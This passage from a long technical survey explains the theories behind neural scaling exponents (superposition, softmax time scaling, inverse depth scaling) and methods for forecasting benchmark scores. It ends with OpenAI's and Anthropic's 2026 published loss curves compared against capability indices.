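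### What plain counting achieves

Simple counting also produces a power law in the amount of data. Suppose a program records how often each node follows each other node, and uses the fractions as its predicted probabilities. Its errors come only from random sampling, so its reducible loss follows Bahri and colleagues' variance-limited scaling and is proportional to 1/D, where D is the number of steps in the walk. For this graph, that loss is about 49,000/D nats, or 0.05 nats after a million steps. Ten times the data cut the transformers' reducible loss by a factor of only 5.6, compared with 10 for counting. Counting doesn't explain this lower exponent or the power law in the number of parameters.

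### From word pairs to real text

Barkeshli and colleagues then made the sequences more like language. The simplest version was a walk between words, in which the chance of each next word depended only on the current word. They calculated these chances from counts of word pairs in web pages. For the intermediate versions, they trained transformers with one or two layers on the web pages and used the text these models generated.

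| Training sequences | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random graph, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Random graph, 50,000 nodes | 2.44 | 1.36 |
| Graph with a heavy-tailed number of neighbours, 8,192 nodes | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Word pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
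| Real web pages | 0.50 | 0.41 |

As the sequences came closer to real text, the parameter exponent fell by half and then levelled off, while the data exponent fell more gradually. The graph whose connections followed a power law had almost the same data exponent as the random graph of the same size.

The experiment shows that a power law in the loss doesn't require one in the data. The exponents changed a great deal with the size of the graph, so the experiment doesn't show that all networks share the same ones. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that the fitted exponents depend on the range of the fit, and that the graph results needed a careful search for the best training settings. They suggest that power laws might still develop in the network's internal representations even when the data have none.

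### More features than dimensions

A model's width, m, is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. Widths are typically a few thousand, but a model has to represent tens of thousands of tokens, as well as many abstract concepts. It can do this through superposition, storing more features than it has dimensions, so their representations overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that these overlaps produce a power law of their own.

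Liu and colleagues adapted a toy model from researchers at Anthropic. Each input is a list of 10,240 features, and on average about one of them is active. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m between 8 and 1,024, and then tries to reconstruct it. Every feature has its own vector of m numbers. They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks a network's parameters. Positive values made the vectors of rare features vanish, and negative values pushed every vector towards a length of 1.

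With weak superposition, the network stores the most common features cleanly and ignores the others, so the loss is the total frequency of the ignored features. If the frequency of the i-th feature is proportional to i^−a and the network stores m features, the loss is proportional to m^−(a−1). This is the same calculation as in Michaud and colleagues' theory of skills, and it gives a power law only if the frequencies follow one.

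With strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and the error comes from the overlaps between them. Liu and colleagues tested feature frequencies that fell exponentially, as a power law, and linearly. The loss followed a power law in all three cases, with exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. Their power-law frequencies had an exponent, a, of 1.2. At that value, doubling the width should cut the loss by about 13% with weak superposition and by half with strong superposition.

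### Why the overlaps give 1/width

The exponent of 1 follows from geometry:

1. Suppose that features i and j have vectors of length 1 and that only feature j is active. The network reads off feature i from the overlap (the dot product) of the two vectors. The right answer is zero, so the overlap is an error, and the loss grows as its square.
2. Choose m perpendicular axes so that the first lies along vector i. The overlap is then the component of vector j along the first axis.
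3. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of vector j's m components add up to 1.
4. If vector j points in no special direction, all its components have the same average square, which must be 1/m.
5. The average squared overlap is therefore 1/m, and the loss is proportional to 1/m.

Training can arrange the vectors better than chance, but not by much. Among n vectors in m dimensions, the largest squared overlap is always at least

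(n − m) / (m·(n − 1))

For 50,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, this limit is 0.00098, compared with an average of 0.001 for random directions. The calculation doesn't involve feature frequencies, so they should affect the coefficient but not the exponent.

The exponent rises above 1 when frequencies are very uneven. Only about m²/2 vectors can spread out evenly, and the rest have to crowd together. In the toy model, when a was above 1.5, the crowded rare features dominated the loss and the exponent rose to about 2(a − 1). Liu and colleagues found this rule by experiment and can explain only its two extremes. Word frequencies have an a of about 1, well inside the range where the exponent stays at 1.

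The limit above falls to zero when m equals n, since every feature can then have its own perpendicular direction. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, the researchers expect the power law to break down when a model's width reaches the size of its vocabulary. The formula implies that the curve would start to bend earlier, because at half that width the limit is already half of 1/m. But the power law could also continue beyond that width. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu (2026) reports that overlaps between tokens show no sign of levelling off in existing models, and infers that models may need far more features than they have dimensions.

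### Overlaps in open models

Liu and colleagues examined the final layers of four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between the tokens' vectors was roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the model's width. Allowing for a floor on the loss, they found that it fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

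These values are close to 1, but they are indirect evidence. Random vectors also have squared overlaps of about 1/m, so the measurement shows that tokens share dimensions but not that this sharing causes the loss. Wider models also usually have more layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that those layers may account for part of the 0.91.

In their review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe superposition only as a proposed explanation of scaling laws. They call for separate tests of whether features overlap and whether a decoder can still recover them. These tests are difficult in trained networks because the features are usually unknown. Liu and colleagues used tokens as a substitute for the features and measured only the overlaps.

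### An exponent of 1/3 for training time

Liu and Gore argue that the scaling exponents of today's language models are fixed at 1 for width, 1 for depth (the number of layers) and 1/3 for training time. They think these models form a universality class, a group of systems that share the same exponents, as some magnets do, and that changes to the data or the design affect only the coefficients.

The exponent for training time comes from softmax, the function that turns the final layer's score for each token into a probability. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so a token whose score is 1 higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely, and one whose score is 10 higher is about 22,000 times as likely. Confident predictions therefore need widely spread scores. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*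 that the scores spread more and more slowly as training continues.

Suppose the network already has the scores in the right proportions and only needs to multiply them all by a larger factor, s. Suppose also that s is still far from its ideal value.

1. If the two leading scores differ by g before the multiplication, the network hesitates between them only when s·g is about 1 or less.
2. Very small gaps are about as common as slightly larger ones, so the share of predictions with a gap below 1/s is proportional to 1/s. The remaining loss is therefore proportional to 1/s.
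3. The slope of the loss is then proportional to 1/s². Training changes s at a rate proportional to this slope, so ds/dτ ∝ 1/s², where τ is the training time, measured by adding up the learning rates of all the steps.
4. The solution for large τ is s³ ∝ τ, or s ∝ τ^(1/3).
5. The remaining loss is proportional to τ^(−1/3).

Halving this part of the loss takes eight times as much training. Liu and colleagues derive step 2 differently, using an expansion from statistical physics in which 1/s acts as a temperature.

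The argument requires peaked targets, in which a few tokens have most of the probability. In one-layer networks, the loss fell roughly exponentially with flat targets but as a power law with an exponent near 1/3 with peaked targets. Adding a power law to the data did not change the exponent. For four Pythia language models, fits that included a loss floor gave exponents between 0.31 and 0.37.

The Pythia models also showed behavior that the theory does not fully explain. The spread of their scores first grew roughly as τ^(1/3), as in step 4, but then stopped growing while the loss continued to fall at the same rate. Liu and colleagues think the later improvement comes from changes in the parameters' directions instead of their size. They saw a similar pattern in a toy model but could not derive an exponent of 1/3 for it.

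Softmax also appears in a transformer's attention layers, which determine how much each earlier token matters. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) finds that every softmax that learns a peaked distribution can add its own τ^(−1/3) term to the loss. Without softmax, the exponent can take other values. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds a training-time exponent of about 1, regardless of the data, in a toy model with superposition and squared error. Without superposition, the exponent in that model depends on the data.

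### An exponent of 1 for depth

In a transformer, each layer adds an update to the list of numbers that represents a token. The layers might divide the work in three ways, which Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, set out to tell apart:

- Each layer builds on more abstract features from the layer before. How the loss depends on depth is then a matter of how the data are structured.
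- The layers follow a smooth path in small steps. More layers trace the path more accurately, and the loss falls as 1/depth³.
- The layers all attempt much the same transformation, and their errors partly cancel. The loss falls as 1/depth.

The last exponent comes from averaging. If ℓ layers make independent errors of similar size, averaging divides the squared error by ℓ, so the loss is proportional to 1/ℓ. Liu and Tegmark suggested that averaging has the same effect in wide networks.

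The Pythia models mostly fitted this description. In one with 410 million parameters, the middle layers made small updates of similar size for 99.6% of tokens. Across models, the size of the updates was inversely proportional to depth. Successive updates pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which is evidence against a smooth path. Liu and colleagues also fitted separate terms for width, depth and data to about 200 of the Chinchilla results, and found exponents of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data.

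The depth exponent has a wide margin of error but is clearly below 3. That alone doesn't rule out a smooth path, because toy networks that had to learn a smooth path reached an exponent of 3 only after thorough training. The exponent stayed near 1 for much longer when the targets were peaked, as they are in language. The case for averaging therefore depends mainly on the updates having unrelated directions. Liu and colleagues say they cannot exclude other mechanisms, and they did not explain why layers should behave alike. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) addresses that question and also notes that in simplified transformers with linear attention, the power law in depth does come from a power law in the data.

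### From three exponents to the Chinchilla formula

Liu and Gore add the three effects to a floor, L₀:

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

Here c_τ, c_m and c_ℓ are coefficients. A large transformer has about 12·m²·ℓ parameters, which leads to the exponents for parameters and compute:

1. One per cent more width costs twice as many parameters as one per cent more depth. At the best shape it must also lower the loss by twice as much, so c_m/m = 2·c_ℓ/ℓ.
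2. The best ratio of width to depth is therefore constant, and N is proportional to m³. The terms for width and depth both fall as N^(−1/3).
3. If a model reads its text once, in batches of a fixed size and with similar learning rates, D is proportional to τ. The term for training time becomes a term in D^(−1/3).
4. The result is the Chinchilla formula with α and β both equal to 1/3. The compute exponent is αβ/(α + β), which is 1/6.

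Halving the reducible loss then takes 2⁶, or 64, times as much compute, between the factors of 50 and 90 from the two Chinchilla fits. At the compute-optimal split, half of the reducible loss comes from limited training, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth.

The theory also explains why Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape has little effect on its loss. For the Chinchilla models, the best width is about 64 times the number of layers, but any ratio from 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%. At a ratio of 64, a model as wide as GPT-2's vocabulary would have about 24 trillion parameters, which is roughly the size at which the width law could end.

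This explanation is simple, and its exponents are close to Chinchilla's 0.34 and 0.28. But Liu describes the project as an attempt to explain those values, so it did not predict them in advance. The Pythia results are also only a weak test of the width and depth laws, because Liu and Gore fitted three constants to six models. The evidence for the time law is stronger because each model supplies a whole training curve.

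### Inherited or generic exponents

The two kinds of theory predict different data exponents. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* predicts 0.14 for Wikipedia and 0.19 for children's stories, based on how correlations and uncertainty fall in each text. Liu and Gore predict 1/3 for both. The corrected Chinchilla value of 0.37 is closer to 1/3, but the lower predictions were compared with curves fitted without a floor for irreducible loss. If half of a model's loss is irreducible, a true exponent of 1/3 looks like 0.17 in such a fit, so part of the disagreement may come from the fitting.

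Liu and Gore suggest that each prediction could be right at a different stage of training. Early on, the model's output probabilities are fairly flat, softmax has little effect, and the data determine the exponent. Later the probabilities become peaked and the loss follows the 1/3 law. This can't happen if the two effects simply add up, because the term with the smaller exponent shrinks more slowly and would dominate late in training rather than early. The suggestion works only if the data stop determining the exponent once the probabilities are peaked, which nobody has shown.

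The universality theory also can't explain why most of Cagnetta and colleagues' rescaled loss curves for different context lengths fell onto one another, since Liu and Gore's formula does not include context length.

Training a model repeatedly on the same text would help to distinguish the theories. Liu and Gore expect the loss to keep falling with further training steps, even without new text, if the text is varied enough. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, a model can detect correlations only up to a distance set by the amount of text, however many times it trains on that text.

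A more decisive experiment would vary the power law in the data, hold the network, training method and peakedness of the targets fixed, and include a floor in the fit to every curve. The exponents should change by a predictable amount if they are inherited from the data, but only the coefficients should change if the exponents are generic. Liu and Gore call for such controlled changes to measure the coefficients, and Barkeshli and colleagues propose gradually varying how uneven the walker's choices are. Neither team has yet reported such results for large models.

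Smaller experiments have given mixed results. The exponents changed with the data in Michaud and colleagues' parity puzzles but stayed at 1/3 in the one-layer softmax networks. Barkeshli and colleagues' experiments on simplified texts come closest to a test on language, and their results are evidence against fixed exponents. Their networks all had two layers, so a loss proportional to 1/width would give a parameter exponent between 0.5 and 1, depending on how much of the model is its embedding. The measured exponents, 0.98 for word pairs and 0.50 for web pages, both fit that range, but if exponents were fixed, similar networks should have had similar exponents on both. Liu and Gore could reply that these networks were small and that word pairs are much less predictable than real text, so the predictions may not have been peaked enough for their theory to apply.

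Researchers could also keep the data fixed and change the network. If the exponents are generic, replacing softmax or making layers do different jobs could produce a steeper curve on the same text. Liu's most optimistic estimate is a compute exponent of 1/2. With that exponent, halving the reducible loss would take 4 times the compute instead of 64 times.

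## Predicting test scores from smaller training runs

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasts of GPT-4's loss and of its ability to write working programs. A developer who can forecast only a model's loss doesn't know whether the model will have that ability.

To predict GPT-4's final loss, OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It fitted a power law with a floor to their losses on its own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction soon after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and the prediction was accurate.

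For programming, it used HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that each ask for a short Python function. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Among models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, C, OpenAI found that

−(average of ln pass rate) = a·C^(−k)

where a and k are positive constants. It recorded its forecasts before training finished, with the problems divided into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

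The forecasts left out the 15 hardest problems. If a model never solves a problem, its pass rate is zero, which has no logarithm, so the method can't forecast a much larger model's success on problems that small models never solve. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and compute secret, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

The report also gives an example of a trend that reversed. In the task Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was wise, regardless of how it turned out. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 did much better than the smaller models, so extrapolating from them would have wrongly predicted a further drop.

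### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

The loss is an average over a very large number of tokens, and any increase in a token's probability lowers it. A test may have only a few hundred questions, and each answer usually counts as either right or wrong.

Suppose each question has one right answer, ten tokens long. Each model in a series has ten times the compute of the one before and half the loss on these tokens. A model with a loss of ℓ nats per token gives the right token a probability of e^(−ℓ). If errors on different tokens are independent, the model gets all ten tokens right with probability e^(−10ℓ).

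| Relative compute | Loss per token | One token right | Wrong tokens per answer | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

The negative logarithm of the last column is 10ℓ, which halves at every step, so it is a power law in compute, like OpenAI's formula for HumanEval. A researcher could forecast the later scores by measuring the smallest model's score accurately, but that would take many thousands of questions, because the model gets only about one in 3,000 right. On a test of 100 questions, it would almost always score zero and the next model would get about two right, so a researcher who had only these two models might conclude that neither had the ability.

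The exponent also depends on how many attempts the model is allowed at each problem. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits a similar formula to results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. The exponent for compute rises from 0.12 to 0.375 as the number of attempts increases.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

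Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of examples of abilities they called emergent, meaning that larger models have them and smaller ones do not. By their definition, nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from smaller models. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score rose sharply. On another test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause, but Google's PaLM later did better than guessing with a broadly similar design and about eight times the compute.

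Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that such jumps come mainly from how answers are scored. The table above follows their reasoning. They tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. As the models grew, the share of fully correct answers jumped, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In the BIG-bench collection, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the model's top choice was correct.

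Wei and colleagues had already conceded part of this. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss improved while the scores were still near chance. They added that this didn't explain why the scores jumped or let them predict at what scale a jump would occur.

Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters throughout training on up to 3 trillion tokens. On eight of twelve tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell, but on the other four, including MMLU and GSM8K, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. For MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct answer, which has no built-in threshold, and it began to rise at the same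 loss.

The question format may explain part of this. Models usually answer MMLU questions by choosing a letter from A to D, which requires matching each answer to its letter. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, note that this skill appears only in models with several billion parameters. When they instead compared the probabilities of the full answers, MMLU scores improved smoothly, starting with much smaller models. The jump that Du and colleagues saw could therefore be real but have little to do with knowledge of the exam subjects.

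A smooth measure helps a forecaster only if it can be converted into the score people care about. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined a task in which models unscramble words. The number of wrong tokens was only weakly related to the share of fully correct answers, so a good forecast of wrong tokens would not have given a useful forecast of that share.

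Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in a score is not good evidence of a jump inside the model, but they allowed that some abilities might not improve smoothly. In Michaud and colleagues' theory of skills, for example, a model improves suddenly on particular predictions while its total loss falls smoothly.

### Probability on the wrong answers

A multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 1% and one wrong answer 0.5%, with the other choices negligible. A larger model gives them 2% and 3%. The probability of the right answer has doubled, but its share among the choices has fallen from 67% to 40%, so the larger model gets the question wrong.

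Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured this effect in five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the model's result and training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the result was the probability of the right answer. When they divided that probability by the total for all the listed choices, the correlation was above 0.75 for only about 40% of questions. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relation further.

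They also tried the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities and gives partial credit. Using this score had made several jumps disappear in the 2023 paper, but here it did not restore the lost correlation, because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to wrong answers. To make a test predictable, a forecaster would therefore need a scaling law for those probabilities in addition to a smooth scoring rule. Schaeffer and colleagues think finding such a law may be possible.

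### Forecasting in two steps or one

Bhagia and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, forecast the scores of two models from 16 small ones. The small models had 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The targets had 7 and 13 billion and trained on about 4 and 5 trillion tokens. All the small runs together used less than 1% of the compute of the two targets. The method has two steps:

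1. Fit the Chinchilla formula to the loss on the correct answers of one test, and use it to forecast the large model's loss on those answers.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve to the small models' scores against that loss, and read off the large model's score.

| Test | 7B forecast | 7B actual | 13B forecast | 13B actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
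| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

The first four forecasts were within about 2 points of the actual scores, and the other four were off by 6.9 points on average. Forecasts for the two ARC tests were the least accurate because the first step predicted too high a loss, and the second added to the error by predicting too low a score even for the correct loss. Scores on these tests also varied more between neighbouring points in training, which makes them harder to forecast by any method.

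Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the intermediate loss. After rescaling each score, Q, so that guessing counts as zero, they fitted

−ln Q = A/C^α

where A and α are constants for each test. This is again the form that the ten-token example produces. They trained 130 models at Apple, with up to 17 billion parameters, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. The formula, fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, forecast the larger runs with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The error was only 0.5 points on a set of science questions but 5.6 on GSM8K.

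In a separate comparison on the same models, the direct formula was off by an average of 1.5 points, and two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7. These errors were about 2% of the score for the direct formula and 6% to 7% for the two-step versions. Krajewski and colleagues say the two-step method does worse because errors in its first step carry over into the second.

This doesn't settle which method is better. The largest run that Krajewski and colleagues forecast had only 6.7 times the compute of the largest run they fitted. Bhagia and colleagues forecast runs with about 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest fitted run, and found that predicting in two steps worked better than in one on MMLU and HellaSwag. Nobody has compared the methods on the same models when forecasting runs that much larger.

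Both methods assume that one simple curve suits every test. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that some scores level off or even fall as models grow. Its alternative is a neural network that uses the training histories of published models to learn how scores tend to develop. On 66 tasks its average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves. But the network needs a model's earlier scores, so it is better suited to forecasting the rest of a training run than to planning one.

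### The best score that a given amount of compute can buy

These forecasts concern models straight after pretraining. Developers then train them further, for example to follow instructions, and models with the same pretraining compute can end up with very different scores. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore estimated the scores that the best models reach. They collected results for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks and fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of the models at each level of compute should fall below. At 10²⁴ operations, the curve is at 83% for following instructions and 54% for hard mathematics problems.

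They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. On four of the benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That margin applies to the share of models, not to their scores. Each check looked only about three months ahead. On a later set of models, released up to March 2026, the old curves still mostly marked the upper limit.

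Mathematics was the main exception. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the estimated limit for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hard mathematics problems. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge than the mathematics problems do, it rose from 15% to 52%. Better training methods and data can therefore raise a score greatly without a larger model, and a curve fitted to earlier models can't predict that increase.

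### A forecast for early 2026

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that a model has to fix by editing code and running commands. The forecast is now old enough to check. It started from release dates because developers no longer publish the training compute of most leading models. A straight line linked the release date to a rating based on users' preferences between chatbots, and an S-shaped curve linked that rating to the benchmark score. The paper therefore forecast the pace of progress and did not extrapolate from smaller training runs.

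The score depends heavily on the software that lets the model use a computer. With simple software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems, while the best public system using the same model solved 62%. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that scores would reach about 55% with simple software and 85% with the best software by early 2026 (the paper's abstract gives 54% and 87%).

In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best scores at the time. The higher forecast was about 4 points too high. That is a good result, since a forecast of no progress would have missed by 19 points and the method's typical error on past data was nearly 10 points. The lower forecast was much too low. On the benchmark's own leaderboard for models run in a minimal program with only a command line, Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 74%.

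The gap between simple and elaborate software had shrunk from 29 points to about 7. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored models trained to reason at length before answering, and that progress might therefore be faster than it predicted. Reinforcement learning can raise scores like these without lowering the pretraining loss. This training may have taught models to do some of what the elaborate software once did.

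### Which forecasts succeed

Forecasts work best when the small and large models have the same design, data mixture and training method. In Du and colleagues' experiments, models of different sizes with the same loss had nearly the same test scores. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports the same result for models with 14 to 600 million parameters, whether they trained on repeated text or on paraphrases of it.

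Forecasts can fail when the training recipe changes. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better data and differences in design as possible reasons. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on general web text, scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance, so the curves from their main experiments would have been useless for those models.

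Averaging over many tests also helps, because some of the errors cancel. Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts for the larger model were off by 4.2 points on a typical test, but the average of the eight forecasts was 2.8 points from the average score. The errors didn't cancel completely because six of the eight forecasts were too low. According to Pimpale and colleagues, earlier work on BIG-bench found that overall performance was predictable but performance on individual tasks was not.

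Abilities that no small model shows are the hardest to predict. OpenAI left out the hardest programming problems, Krajewski and colleagues fitted only scores at least 5 points above chance, and Bhagia and colleagues dropped two tests on which the small models did not improve steadily. The published prediction errors therefore come mostly from tests on which small models were already improving, much as the errors for Wright's law come from technologies that kept getting cheaper.

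## The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

AI companies rarely publish the pretraining loss of their leading models. In November 2026, OpenAI did so for its models from GPT-3.5 onwards, in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with Anthropic's curve. Outsiders can use the two posts to compare the models' loss with their test scores and to see how loss has changed over the years.

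### Which abilities came at which loss

Pachocki reports log-perplexity, another name for the loss. The test text is OpenAI's internal codebase, so the values can't be compared with Chinchilla's, which come from different text. In the table, the typical probability is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens.

| Loss | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
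|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Expected: further transformative abilities, of unknown kinds |

The small difference between 40% and 47% compounds over a long text. A fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the model about 3.3 million (e^15) times as likely to produce a correct passage of 100 tokens.

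By November 2026, OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki writes that nobody could have predicted that these abilities would appear at these losses, and he does not know which abilities to expect at 0.68 to 0.70. The forecast that something important will happen in that range is therefore hard to test.

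The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that lower loss may not have caused the gains in mathematics, because many other things about the models were improving at the same time. To forecast an ability from loss, a researcher needs scores on the same test at several levels of loss, as Bhagia and colleagues had for their small models. Pachocki gives no success rates on the open problems at higher losses. If those rates were close to zero, OpenAI would have faced the same difficulty it had with the hardest programming problems before GPT-4.

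### Is the shape of the curve real?

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The loss then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that this shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that it has little test data.

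Such an artefact could arise if parts of the test code, or close copies, leaked into the training data of later models, because their loss would then fall without any general improvement. A result from Microsoft makes a leak less likely to be the full explanation. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base on the same text and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft presumably had not trained its model on OpenAI's internal code, so a loss well below GPT-4's does not seem to require a leak.

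Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and Mowshowitz reports a separate concern that the flat part of the curve may not correct for this. If a new method splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model has an 11% higher loss per token. A loss of 0.91 would become 1.01, a change larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An uncorrected curve could therefore hide real progress. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested measuring loss per byte instead, which would also make it easier to compare models from different companies.

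Pachocki acknowledges that companies use different test texts and training data, and that loss doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, can change a model's abilities without changing this loss. To measure the effect, Kaplan compared loss with a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

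The original index comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. It gives each model a capability, c, and each benchmark a difficulty, b, and a steepness, s. The expected score is then

1/(1 + e^(−s(c − b)))

This is an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI explains that the index can compare models released far apart in time, even after the strongest have reached the top of the older benchmarks. The scale connects all the models as long as each one shares some benchmarks with the next.

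*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the index's arbitrary scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Anthropic has its own version, which includes many internal benchmarks, and according to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. The table lists OpenAI's losses alongside scores from both indices. The public scores come from Epoch AI. Anthropic's scores and the losses in the last four rows come from *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 on Kaplan's post.

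| Model | Loss | Epoch's index | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 118.6 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 125.8 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 128.3 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.3 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 146.8 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137.2 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's version. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores below both o1 and o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

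Pachocki had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss. Kaplan objected, among other things, that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Ranking models by loss would mislead a forecaster for the same reason.

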